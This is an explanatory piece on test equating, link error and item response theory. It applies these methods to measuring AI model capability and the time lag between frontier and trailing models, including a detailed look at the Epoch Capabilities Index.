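How much growth a vertical scale shows depends on which questions the grades share. Suppose third-graders get 80% of the questions on third-grade material right and fourth-graders get 88%. On fourth-grade material, which the younger children have barely met, the figures are 30% and 70%. On the logistic scale used earlier, a year of school is worth 0.6 units by the first set of questions and 1.7 units by the second. Both results are correct, but they measure growth on different material. Similarly, the AI frontier will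 seem to move much more slowly if an analyst links benchmarks through an old test that the best models have nearly mastered than if the shared test covers a skill that developers have only recently begun to train.

### Link error and how it builds up

Even a well-chosen set of anchor items is only a sample. Another set would have given a slightly different conversion, and the uncertainty that this adds to a comparison over time is called link error. In a simple case, each anchor item gives its own estimate of how far the new group is ahead of the old one. If those estimates have a standard deviation of s, then

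link error = s / √(number of anchor items)

If s is 0.5 units, the link error is 0.11 units with 20 anchor items and 0.22 units with five. In the earlier example, where the frontier gains a quarter of a unit a month, those errors equal about two weeks and almost a month of progress. Testing more candidates doesn't reduce them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes link errors for PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives these values, in PISA points, for comparisons with the 2018 results:

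| Earlier test | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |
| 2012 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| 2009 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 2006 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2003 | 7.77 | 2.80 | none |
| 2000 | 4.04 | none | none |

The OECD combines the link error with the ordinary standard errors of the two results:

standard error of a change = √(SE of later score² + SE of earlier score² + link error²)

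Suppose a country's reading score fell by ten points between 2015 and 2018, with a standard error of three points in each year. Ignoring the link error, the standard error of the change is 4.2 points, and the fall is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Including the link error raises the standard error to 5.8 points, and the fall is no longer significant.

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students aged about 15 gain around 20 points in a year of schooling. The link error for reading between 2015 and 2018 is therefore equivalent to roughly a fifth of a school year, and the 95% margin from linking alone is about two-fifths of a year in either direction.

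Link error matters only for comparisons over time. In PISA it moves every country's score up or down together, so it cancels out when the OECD compares two countries in the same year. Likewise, the score gap between two AI models tested on the same version of a benchmark contains no link error. A lag measured in months does contain it if evaluators have changed the test since the frontier reached the trailing model's level, because the calculation compares a score on the new test with scores on the old one.

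Error grows when analysts link several tests in a chain. If each link has an independent random error of two points, the total error is √4 × 2, or four points, after four links and six points after nine. A bias that always goes in the same direction grows faster, and one point per link becomes nine points after nine links. Researchers found that the SAT's scale drifted between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's developers linked each new form to four old ones, which made a bad link easier to spot and limited its effect.

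PISA's published link errors don't grow steadily with time. The reading error is largest for 2003 and falls back to 4.04 for 2000. This is possible because the OECD recalculated countries' earlier average scores on the 2018 scale and measured how far they differed from the scores it had originally published, rather than adding up the errors of successive links. Robitzsch and Lüdtke found in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA* (2022) that this method captures different kinds of uncertainty from the one PISA used until 2012. The figures show how large link errors can be in a careful programme, but they can't be used to predict how quickly errors build up in AI indices.

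### The 1986 reading anomaly

Small changes in how a test is given can also look like a change in ability. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks how well American schoolchildren perform. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a large drop in the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds since the previous test in 1984, while 13-year-olds improved slightly. It was apparently the first such result in the programme's 18 years. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes NAEP's executive director calling it "a real mystery".

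NAEP's officials delayed the results and published them in 1988 without the comparison with earlier years. A panel of experts concluded that changes in the test's design and administration had caused the drop, rather than a real decline in reading ability. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued that the decline was real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*).

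Officials tested students again in 1988 to settle the question, Education Week (1990) reported. The full analysis is in Zwick, Beaton and colleagues' *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to the National Research Council's summary of this research, many very small effects had combined to produce a substantial one that none of them could have produced alone.

AI evaluators often make small changes of this kind, for example to prompts, time limits and marking rules. They can check for an anomaly more easily than NAEP could, by running a few models under both the old and new conditions.

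### *Uncommon Measures*

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents suggested that the country could get comparable results by linking the tests that states and schools already used. Congress asked the National Research Council whether this would work, and the council answered in *Uncommon Measures*.

The committee concluded that it wasn't feasible to put all the existing tests on one scale, or to report individual students' scores from them on the NAEP scale. Linking fewer tests wasn't necessarily more feasible. The National Research Council found that a link could be useful under limited conditions, depending on the tests' content, format, margins of error, uses and stakes for test-takers.

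In the early 1970s, the million-dollar Anchor Test Study linked eight commercial reading tests that made up almost 90% of the reading tests used in the states. About 200,000 students took part in one phase alone. The tests were similar enough to link with reasonable accuracy, and the score conversions were about the same for boys and girls, though not for different racial groups. But by the time the results came out, publishers had changed the tests and the study was obsolete. AI benchmarks change faster than school tests did in the 1970s, so a large study linking them would face the same risk.

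Other links were accurate for averages but not for every group or individual. A link between North Carolina's mathematics test and NAEP predicted statewide results with only modest error, but researchers had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations to get accurate results for different ethnic groups. In a study of four states, the 95% interval for an individual student's converted score was almost two standard deviations wide. Similarly, a conversion between AI benchmarks could be accurate for the average model but consistently overestimate the scores of one company's models.

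Links between tests also went out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on NAEP. The committee explained that teachers had brought their lessons closer to the state tests, which carried rewards or penalties, while nobody had a similar reason to prepare students for NAEP. As the state tests became easier for each new group of students, a conversion that was accurate at first began to overestimate their NAEP scores. AI developers have a similar incentive to train for the benchmarks that customers and journalists follow most closely. The committee advised anyone who relies on a link to recheck it over time and separately for each important group of test-takers.

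## How does item response theory separate a model's capability from a test's difficulty?

Item response theory (IRT) uses the answers to individual items, whereas equating methods convert total scores. It estimates the model capabilities and item difficulties that best explain which models solved which items. Analysts can then compare models that answered different items, if enough shared results connect them.

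### Three formulas for the chance of success

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from Stanford University, define three standard formulas. They use four symbols:

- θ is the capability of the AI model.
- b is the difficulty of the item.
- a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises around its difficulty.
- c is the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right by guessing.

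The one-, two- and three-parameter logistic formulas (1PL, 2PL and 3PL) are named for the number of properties they give each item. The percentages below are for models whose capability is one unit below the item's difficulty, equal to it, and one unit above it.

| Formula | Chance of success | One unit below | Matched | One unit above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
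| 2PL, with a = 2 | 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 3PL, with a = 1 and c = 0.25 | c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)) | 45% | 63% | 80% |

The 1PL formula, the curve used earlier to show what happens near a test's ceiling, assumes that all items separate models equally sharply. The 2PL formula drops that assumption. The 3PL formula suits multiple-choice questions, where a model guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time.

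The 1PL formula shows most clearly how item response theory separates capability from difficulty. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − b). If two models try the same item, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the item's difficulty, b, cancels out. A model that is one unit more capable than another therefore has 2.7 times its odds of success on every item. If the weaker model succeeds 90% of the time on one item and 10% of the time on another, the stronger model succeeds 96% and 23% of the time. The gap is 6 percentage points on the first item and 13 on the second, but both give the same difference in capability.

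This holds only if the formula fits. In the earlier school example, a year of teaching was worth 0.6 units on one set of questions and 1.7 on another, and no single pair of capabilities can explain both numbers.

The choice of formula also determines how much each answer counts. Under 1PL, the estimate of a model's capability depends only on how many items it answered correctly, not on which ones. Under 2PL, items with high discrimination count for more. Truong and Koyejo point out that ranking models by plain accuracy, as most leaderboards do, makes sense only if the 1PL formula fits.

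### Estimating capability and difficulty together

The data form a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. Each cell contains a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. In one of Truong and Koyejo's simulated examples, 100 models answer 50 items. With the 1PL formula, an analyst estimates 150 numbers (100 capabilities and 50 difficulties) from the 5,000 answers.

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed answers most probable. A program might start by setting every capability and difficulty to zero. The formula then predicts that each model has a 50% chance of solving each item, which gives an expected 25 correct answers per model. A model that solved 35 items did better than predicted, so the program raises its capability. An item that only 20 of the 100 models solved was harder than predicted, so the program raises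 its difficulty. The program recalculates the predictions and repeats the adjustments until the predicted totals match the real ones for every model and every item.

The program can skip empty cells, so it can use the incomplete results typical of AI benchmarks. If two models each solved 35 of 50 items but took different items, the one with the harder items gets the higher capability estimate. The program estimates each item's difficulty using the results of other models that tried both sets.

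The 2PL formula is harder to fit because it multiplies two unknowns, discrimination and capability. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) alternate between updating the capabilities with the item parameters held fixed and updating the item parameters with the capabilities held fixed. They warn that this procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

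Estimating capabilities and item difficulties together also distorts the difficulties when a test is short. Adding more models doesn't fix this, because each one adds another capability to estimate. Marginal estimation avoids the problem by assuming that capabilities follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve, and averaging over it. According to Truong and Koyejo, the simpler joint method works well in practice for benchmarks with more than about 100 items.

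### Why the scale needs an arbitrary zero and unit

The answers can't determine where the scale starts. If an analyst adds ten to every capability and every difficulty, the differences stay the same, and so do all the predicted chances of success. Under 2PL the unit is arbitrary too. For any shift m and any positive stretch s, the following changes leave every prediction as it was:

new θ = (θ − m) / s, new b = (b − m) / s, new a = s × a

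Analysts therefore fix the zero and the unit by convention. They might set the average capability of the tested models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, or assign values to two reference models.

The scale convention affects the score gap between two models but not the lag, which is the time one family takes to match the other's score. If the publisher multiplies the scale by 100, a gap of two units becomes a gap of 200, but two models with equal scores on one version of the scale have equal scores on all of them.

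Capability estimates from separate calibrations, meaning separate runs of the estimation, may not be comparable. If each run sets the average model's capability to zero, a run that includes newer and better models will give an old model a lower estimate. A 2.0 from last year's run and a 2.0 from this year's then represent different levels of capability, and an analyst who treats them as equal when measuring a lag will get the wrong date.

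### What saturation does to the estimates

IRT can give the precision of a test separately for each level of capability. Under 2PL, the information that one item provides about a model is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of solving it. Information adds up over the items, and the standard error of the model's capability is 1 / √(total information). An item is most informative when P is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict. The table shows how quickly the information falls as a model outgrows a test. The last column gives the number of items needed for a standard error of 0.14 units, or just over half a month if the frontier gains a quarter of a unit a month, as in the earlier examples.

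| Capability minus difficulty | Chance of success (a = 1) | Information per item (a = 1) | Information per item (a = 2) | Items needed (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.42 | 254 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.0099 | 1,107 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.0066 | 0.00018 | 7,521 |

When a model's ability is five units above the difficulty of items with discrimination a = 1, an evaluator needs about 38 times as many items to get the same precision as when ability and difficulty match. Information falls even faster for items with higher discrimination. An item with a = 2 provides four times as much information as one with a = 1 when its difficulty matches the model's ability, but less than a thirtieth as much when the model is five units above it. The items that best separate this year's models may therefore be among the least useful for measuring later ones.

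A test that is too easy for the frontier can still be good enough to measure a lag. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish two kinds of saturation. In ceiling saturation, the best two or three models score about 95% or more. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%, and they argue that only this makes a benchmark obsolete. The information formula supports this view for lags, because the calculation compares the trailing model with older frontier models at about the same level. Suppose today's frontier is three units above a test's difficulty and scores 95%, while a trailing model is eight months, or two units, behind. The trailing model is then only one unit above the difficulty, where each item still provides almost 80% of the maximum information. The score gap is much less certain,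 since it also depends on the exact level of today's frontier.

### Perfect scores

A model that solves every item has no finite maximum-likelihood capability. Suppose it answers 200 items correctly, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The chance of a perfect score would be 26% if its capability were 5 and 99% if it were 10. That chance keeps rising towards 100% as capability increases, so a higher value always fits better. Likewise, an item that no model has solved has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty.

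Analysts get around this by combining the data with a prior, which is an assumption about which capability values are plausible. A common prior is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With that prior, the most probable capability for the model with a perfect score is 3.9. With a standard deviation of 2, the same data give 5.1, a difference of more than four months of frontier progress.

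Priors therefore produce a usable ability estimate, but they still can't separate two models with perfect scores. They also pull every estimate towards the average, most strongly where the data are weakest, so they tend to underestimate the most capable models when those models score close to the maximum.

### Linking two calibrations

The simplest way to put two separate runs on one scale is mean/sigma linking, which applies linear equating to the difficulties of the anchor items. The conversion is

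old scale = A × new scale + B

A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties in the old run divided by the standard deviation of their difficulties in the new run. B is the anchors' mean difficulty in the old run minus A times their mean difficulty in the new run.

Suppose three anchor items had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the old run and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in the new one. The spread is the same, so A is 1. The mean fell from 0 to −0.5, so B is 0.5. The items are as hard as before, but the models in the new run are more capable on average, and setting their average to zero lowered everything else by half a unit. The analyst has to add 0.5 to every new capability, so a model at 2.0 in the new run is at 2.5 on the old scale. Skipping this step would put the model two months too low.

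*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applied item response theory to language models that marked students' answers. Each student answer was an item, and each model's capability was its skill as a marker. To check the fit, the researchers simulated new data from their estimates, fitted the formula again, and matched the means and standard deviations before comparing the results.

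Mean/sigma linking is sensitive to errors in individual anchors, especially when converting scores for models far above them. If random error had put the third anchor at 0.2 in the new run instead of 0.5, A would be 1.17 and B would be 0.70. The model at 2.0 would then convert to 3.04 instead of 2.5. An error of 0.3 units in one item would therefore move the model by more than half a unit, or about two months of progress. Using more anchors, or anchors closer to the frontier's level, would reduce the effect.

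Characteristic-curve methods are less sensitive to badly estimated difficulties. An item's characteristic curve plots the chance of success against capability. The Haebara method chooses A and B so that the old and new curves of each anchor match as closely as possible. The Stocking–Lord method adds up the anchors' curves and matches the totals. Suppose a very hard anchor has an estimated difficulty of 4 in one run and 6 in the other, and no tested model has a capability above 1. Nearly every model should fail the item at either difficulty, so the two curves almost agree over the range that matters. Mean/sigma linking would treat the two-unit difference as real.

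Concurrent calibration avoids the conversion by fitting all the old and new results together. Takayama and Shimizu did this with results from two leaderboards for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. One leaderboard recorded the probability each model assigned to the correct option, and the other recorded only whether the answer was right. Models that appeared on both linked the two sets of results. The researchers still found systematic shifts in capability between the two leaderboards' testing procedures, so fitting everything together doesn't make different test conditions equivalent. Each new fit can also change the capability estimates for old models, and therefore the lags calculated from them, including lags already published.

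Fixed-parameter calibration treats the difficulties from the old run as known and estimates only the capabilities of the new models. It also works in reverse, with anchor models instead of anchor items. When Sun and colleagues wrote new questions to fill gaps in existing benchmarks, they ran models they had already tested on those questions, held the models' capabilities fixed and estimated only the new difficulties. Fixing the old values keeps the scale stable but also preserves any errors in it.

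### Item-level studies of language models

Item-level calibration requires the result for each question, which developers often leave out when they publish a score, so some AI indices treat whole benchmarks as items instead. Large item-level collections do exist, including two from public leaderboards that Truong and Koyejo use. One covers 4,416 models and 21,176 questions, but it includes only open models, so it can't be used to measure how far they trail closed ones. The other, from the HELM project, covers only 172 models but 217,268 questions.

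Studies that collect their own answers usually have far fewer models. Sun and colleagues calibrated 25 benchmarks with 30 to 4,241 items each. They ran 12 models, ranging from very small to 397 billion parameters, on the 21 benchmarks that only require answers to questions. For the other four, which have models carry out longer tasks, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models.

Other researchers use IRT to shorten tests. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the 2PL formula to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. Its method, Fluid Benchmarking, then selects items for each new model individually. It starts with a rough estimate of the model's capability, picks the item that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate after the answer and repeats. Many human exams use this technique, called computerised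 adaptive testing. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety tests.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six other models at many stages of training, using the estimated capabilities to predict how the models would rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. With ten items per benchmark, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for accuracy on ten random items. With 500 items the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so the method helps most when tests are short. On MMLU it gave better predictions and steadier results with fifty times fewer items. About one in 10,000 of the items it selected had a wrong answer key, compared with one in 133 for random selection, because questions with wrong keys tend to have low discrimination and the selection rule avoids those.

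The method is weakest at the frontier. Items that none of the 102 models could solve all get the same maximum difficulty, because the data can't distinguish them. A model better than all 102 quickly reaches those items, and the calibration can't separate the hard ones from the extremely hard ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with newer models. Anyone who uses the calibration to measure a lag would have to refit it each time the frontier moved past it, and then link the new calibration to the old one.

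*Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that writes tests for AI models that control robots, drones and vehicles. The researchers worked with only 11 models and used a 2PL fit to help find weak questions. In one trial with 1,000 drone questions, 49% had a discrimination of at least 0.7, compared with 37% without this step.

Eleven models are enough for rough screening but too few to measure individual items well. Under 1PL, the standard error of an item's difficulty would be 2 / √(number of models) if every model's capability were known and equal to that difficulty. That is 0.60 units with 11 models, 0.20 with 102 and 0.14 with 192. Real errors are larger because most models' capabilities differ from the item's difficulty and are uncertain.

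Sun and colleagues ran their 12 models up to 32 times on each question, which removes much of the luck from each model's result. But as Takayama and Shimizu point out, repeated runs don't add new test-takers. If one of the 12 models is unusually bad at geometry, it will be bad at geometry in every run, and the geometry questions will look harder than they are.

### How stable the estimates were

Sun and colleagues tested the stability of their difficulty estimates by removing each of the 12 models in turn and refitting. For every benchmark they checked, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals, and the lowest correlation from any single removal was about 0.91. These results are encouraging, but the test is not very demanding because each refit uses 11 of the original 12 models.

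A split-half check is harder to pass, because the two fits have no models in common. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks, where a correct answer means a safe or truthful one. They randomly split the models in half and fitted the 2PL formula to each half. On two of the benchmarks, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% and 38% of that discrimination in the other.

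Part of the drop comes from choosing the highest estimates, which are likely to include the luckiest ones. The rest has a cause similar to the problem with perfect scores. If all the stronger models tested happen to get an item right and all the weaker ones get it wrong, a steeper curve always fits better, so the item's discrimination has no finite estimate. This happens more often with fewer models. When the researchers added priors, the same items kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination.

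The two studies also disagree about which formula to use. Sun and colleagues compared 1PL with 2PL using a statistic that penalises extra parameters, and 1PL scored better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. On the other four, technical problems made the 2PL fits unreliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected 1PL on all eight of their benchmarks because discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each one. The number of models probably explains much of the disagreement. A dozen models provide too little data to estimate each item's discrimination separately, so 1PL scores better even if discrimination really does vary between items.

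Stability also depends on leaving the items unchanged. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated versions of MMLU and of MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. Within one language, estimates from separate halves of the model pool were similar. Between languages, some MGSM items kept almost the same difficulty rank, while others moved across nearly the whole range. Translation is an extreme case, but given these results, an analyst shouldn't assume that a reworded question can serve as an anchor.

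Even a very high correlation between two calibrations doesn't rule out a shift of the whole scale. If the second put every difficulty half a unit higher than the first, the correlation would still be 1.0. The accuracy of a lag measured across two calibrations therefore also depends on how their scales are linked.

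## How do current AI indices join many benchmarks into one scale?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as a single item and fits an IRT curve to the models' average scores. The US government's CAISI and the company Artificial Analysis also use IRT scales, and economists have built their own to measure the quality of AI models.

### The 2025 method

The ECI grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho and colleagues describe every score with one formula:

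score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function.

This is the 2PL formula, except that it predicts an average score instead of the chance of solving one question. The slope therefore depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. It is steep if they are all about equally hard, because models go quickly from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. A mix of easy and hard questions makes the slope shallow, since models then improve a few questions at a time.

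The researchers estimated 255 numbers from 1,324 scores, comprising 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. Their program looks for the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values, called regularisation, keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where the data provide little information. The fit takes a few seconds.

The paper fixes the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reading test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit does not use release dates or training costs, so it does not assume the steady rise in capability over time that the paper reports.

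For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. Some of the remaining variation comes from specialisation. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on a test that involved images.

The ECI converts the raw values to more convenient numbers by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150:

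ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

In the paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and OpenAI's o3 has 2.51. Those values would put o3 at 146.7 (130 + 20 × 0.70/0.84).

### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of one best value. It made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare AI models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The error bars in the 2025 paper showed how far a model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they didn't correspond to any particular probability.

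The new program normally draws 4,000 plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's published ECI is its average over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Because each draw contains every model, an analyst can also count the draws in which one model scores higher than another.

The logistic formula is unchanged. According to Epoch AI, actual scores scatter around the predicted score μ in a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1. The amount of scatter is

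standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the benchmark's own noise level. If s is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. The program estimates s separately for each benchmark, so an erratic benchmark has less influence on the results.

A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that this choice affects the index. Suppose a model's only result is a perfect score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1. If Epoch AI enters the score as 99.9%, the model's best-fitting capability is about 44 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty. If it enters 99%, the capability is about 36 points above. A real model's other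 scores would narrow this difference, but it would be largest for models that have nearly mastered many of their benchmarks, which are most likely to be frontier models.

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling. It then uses all of that model's scores, including the extreme ones. The rule makes sense because scores near the middle of the range are much more informative. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates with a simplified calculation that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine a model's ECI to within 0.75 points either way, while a score of 95% would determine it only to within four points.

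Benchmarks also differ in how wide a range of models they can separate. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
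| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates two models near 145 more sharply, but WeirdML stays useful over a much longer stretch of progress.

The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, including some that have long been saturated, such as MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the older benchmarks extend the scale back to earlier models. Epoch AI leaves out tests that produce chess-style ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

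Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 also means that those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, 24 points above GPT-5. If new data put GPT-5 slightly higher and made the raw distance between the two fixed models 5% larger, Claude Fable 5.2 would drop from 174 to about 172 with no change in its own results. Score gaps at the frontier would shrink by the same 5%, but lags would stay the same.

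### Linking through models instead of questions

The ECI links benchmarks through anchor models, which are models tested on two or more of them. Exam boards usually link tests through shared questions, called anchor items, but the ECI can't do this because it uses only average scores and most benchmarks have no questions in common. In a typical case from Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 1, these scores would put the model 1.27 units above the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME and 1.45 units below that of FrontierMath, so FrontierMath would be about 2.7 units harder.

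Any two benchmarks usually have few anchor models in common, and each model has its own strengths and weaknesses. An anchor model that is unusually good at the new test distorts the link between the two tests, just as an anchor question does when one group of students has practised it.

### A worked example with three anchor models

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and three invented models have taken both that test and a new one. Each model's score on the old test gives its capability. Its score on the new test then gives an estimate of the new test's difficulty, assuming for now that the new one also has a slope of 1.

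| Anchor model | Score on old test | Capability | Score on new test | Implied difficulty of new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 1.0 | 9.5% | 3.25 |
| B | 88% | 2.0 | 38% | 2.50 |
| C | 95% | 3.0 | 44% | 3.25 |

The average of the three estimates is 3.0. A new frontier model that has taken only the new test and scored 73% is one unit above this average, so its capability is 4.0. A trailing model that has taken only the old test and scored 88% has a capability of 2.0. The gap is two units, or eight months if the frontier gains a quarter of a unit a month, as in the earlier examples.

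Now suppose only model B had taken both tests. B happens to be good at the kind of question in the new test, so the estimate of that test's difficulty, 2.5, is too low. The frontier model falls to 3.5 and the gap shrinks to six months. If A or C had been the only link, the gap would have been nine months. With only one estimate, the analyst couldn't detect the error because there would be no other estimate to compare it with. With three, the analyst can see how much they vary. Their standard deviation is 0.43, so the link error is 0.43/√3, or 0.25 units, which is one month of progress.

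A single link has a second problem, which is worse. The analyst doesn't really know that the new test's slope is 1. One anchor model provides one equation, and there are two unknowns:

| Assumed slope of new test | Difficulty implied by B alone | Capability of the frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.75 |

All three rows fit B's results perfectly, but their estimates for the frontier model span 2.25 units, or nine months. Testing more models on the new test alone wouldn't help, since each would add one score and one unknown capability. With all three anchor models, the best-fitting slope is 1. With too few anchor models, the answer depends on the program's assumptions about typical slopes. The Bayesian ECI estimates typical slopes from the other benchmarks.

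Anchor models also need scores far from 0% and 100% on both tests. Model C scored 95% on the old test, which is close to the ceiling. If luck had made that score 93% or 97%, C's estimated capability would have been 2.6 or 3.5, and the new test's difficulty, as estimated from C's results, would have moved by the same amount. When a new test is so hard that no model gets a middling score on both tests, the analyst needs tests of intermediate difficulty to connect the two.

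The ECI requires each model to have scores on at least four benchmarks, which helps link the benchmarks to one another. This doesn't guarantee strong links between old and new benchmarks. If evaluators ran new benchmarks only on new models, those benchmarks would be well linked to one another but poorly linked to older ones.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for particular fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. These require only two scores between 5% and 95% within the field. An odd result affects an estimate much more when there are only two such scores than when there are four or more.

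### What can go wrong in the fit

A skill counts for more when more benchmarks cover it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions stayed the same. Suppose one test puts a model at 2.0 and another, equally informative, puts it at 1.0. The combined estimate is 1.5. If the first test is split in two, the estimate rises to about 1.67, a difference of almost three weeks of progress. The Bayesian version has the same weakness, because it would still treat the two halves as separate evidence. In practice, including several competition mathematics benchmarks that test much the same skill has a similar effect.

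Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks when they are new. If every tested model has a capability of 2, the models would average 1.8% on a test with a difficulty of 6 and 0.2% on one with a difficulty of 8. On 50 questions, that is about one correct answer versus none. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The first model to score well on such a test may then look too capable until other models have taken it. If the estimated difficulty were 8 and the true difficulty 6, a score of 50% would overstate the model's capability by eight months of progress, though its results on other benchmarks would reduce the error. Like ceiling effects, these errors affect today's score gap more than the lag.

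Differences in how evaluators run the tests also affect the scale. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but takes other scores from outside sources, which often use different scaffolds (the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools) for different models. If an anchor model was tested with a poor scaffold on the old benchmark and a good one on the new benchmark, the new benchmark will appear easier than it is, and models tested only on it will get capability estimates that are too low. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by adding its own results and those of independent leaderboards, which also publish unflattering scores.

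Old scores change at each refit because a new result for one model changes the estimates for benchmarks, which in turn change the estimates for other models. Epoch AI describes these shifts as slight and says it may also reconsider the two fixed points. Some shifts have been larger. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 fell from about seven points in October 2025 to under three in May 2026. In the Rosetta Stone paper's values, from late 2025, the gap is three or four points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the lower fixed point. Part of the difference may come from the models' effort settings. Even so, comparing gaps published in different months mixes two scales, so an analyst should recalculate both gaps from the same fit.

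The distances between models are less stable than their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast quality-adjusted AI prices fall. Its main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination produced almost the same ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the spacing between them enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds of the original figure. A lag found by matching scores depends mostly on order, so it should be more robust than Zhu's price index. But even with a correlation of 0.998, models with similar scores can still swap places, and if a trailing model swaps places with an old frontier model, its lag can change by months.

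### CAISI's scale for individual tasks

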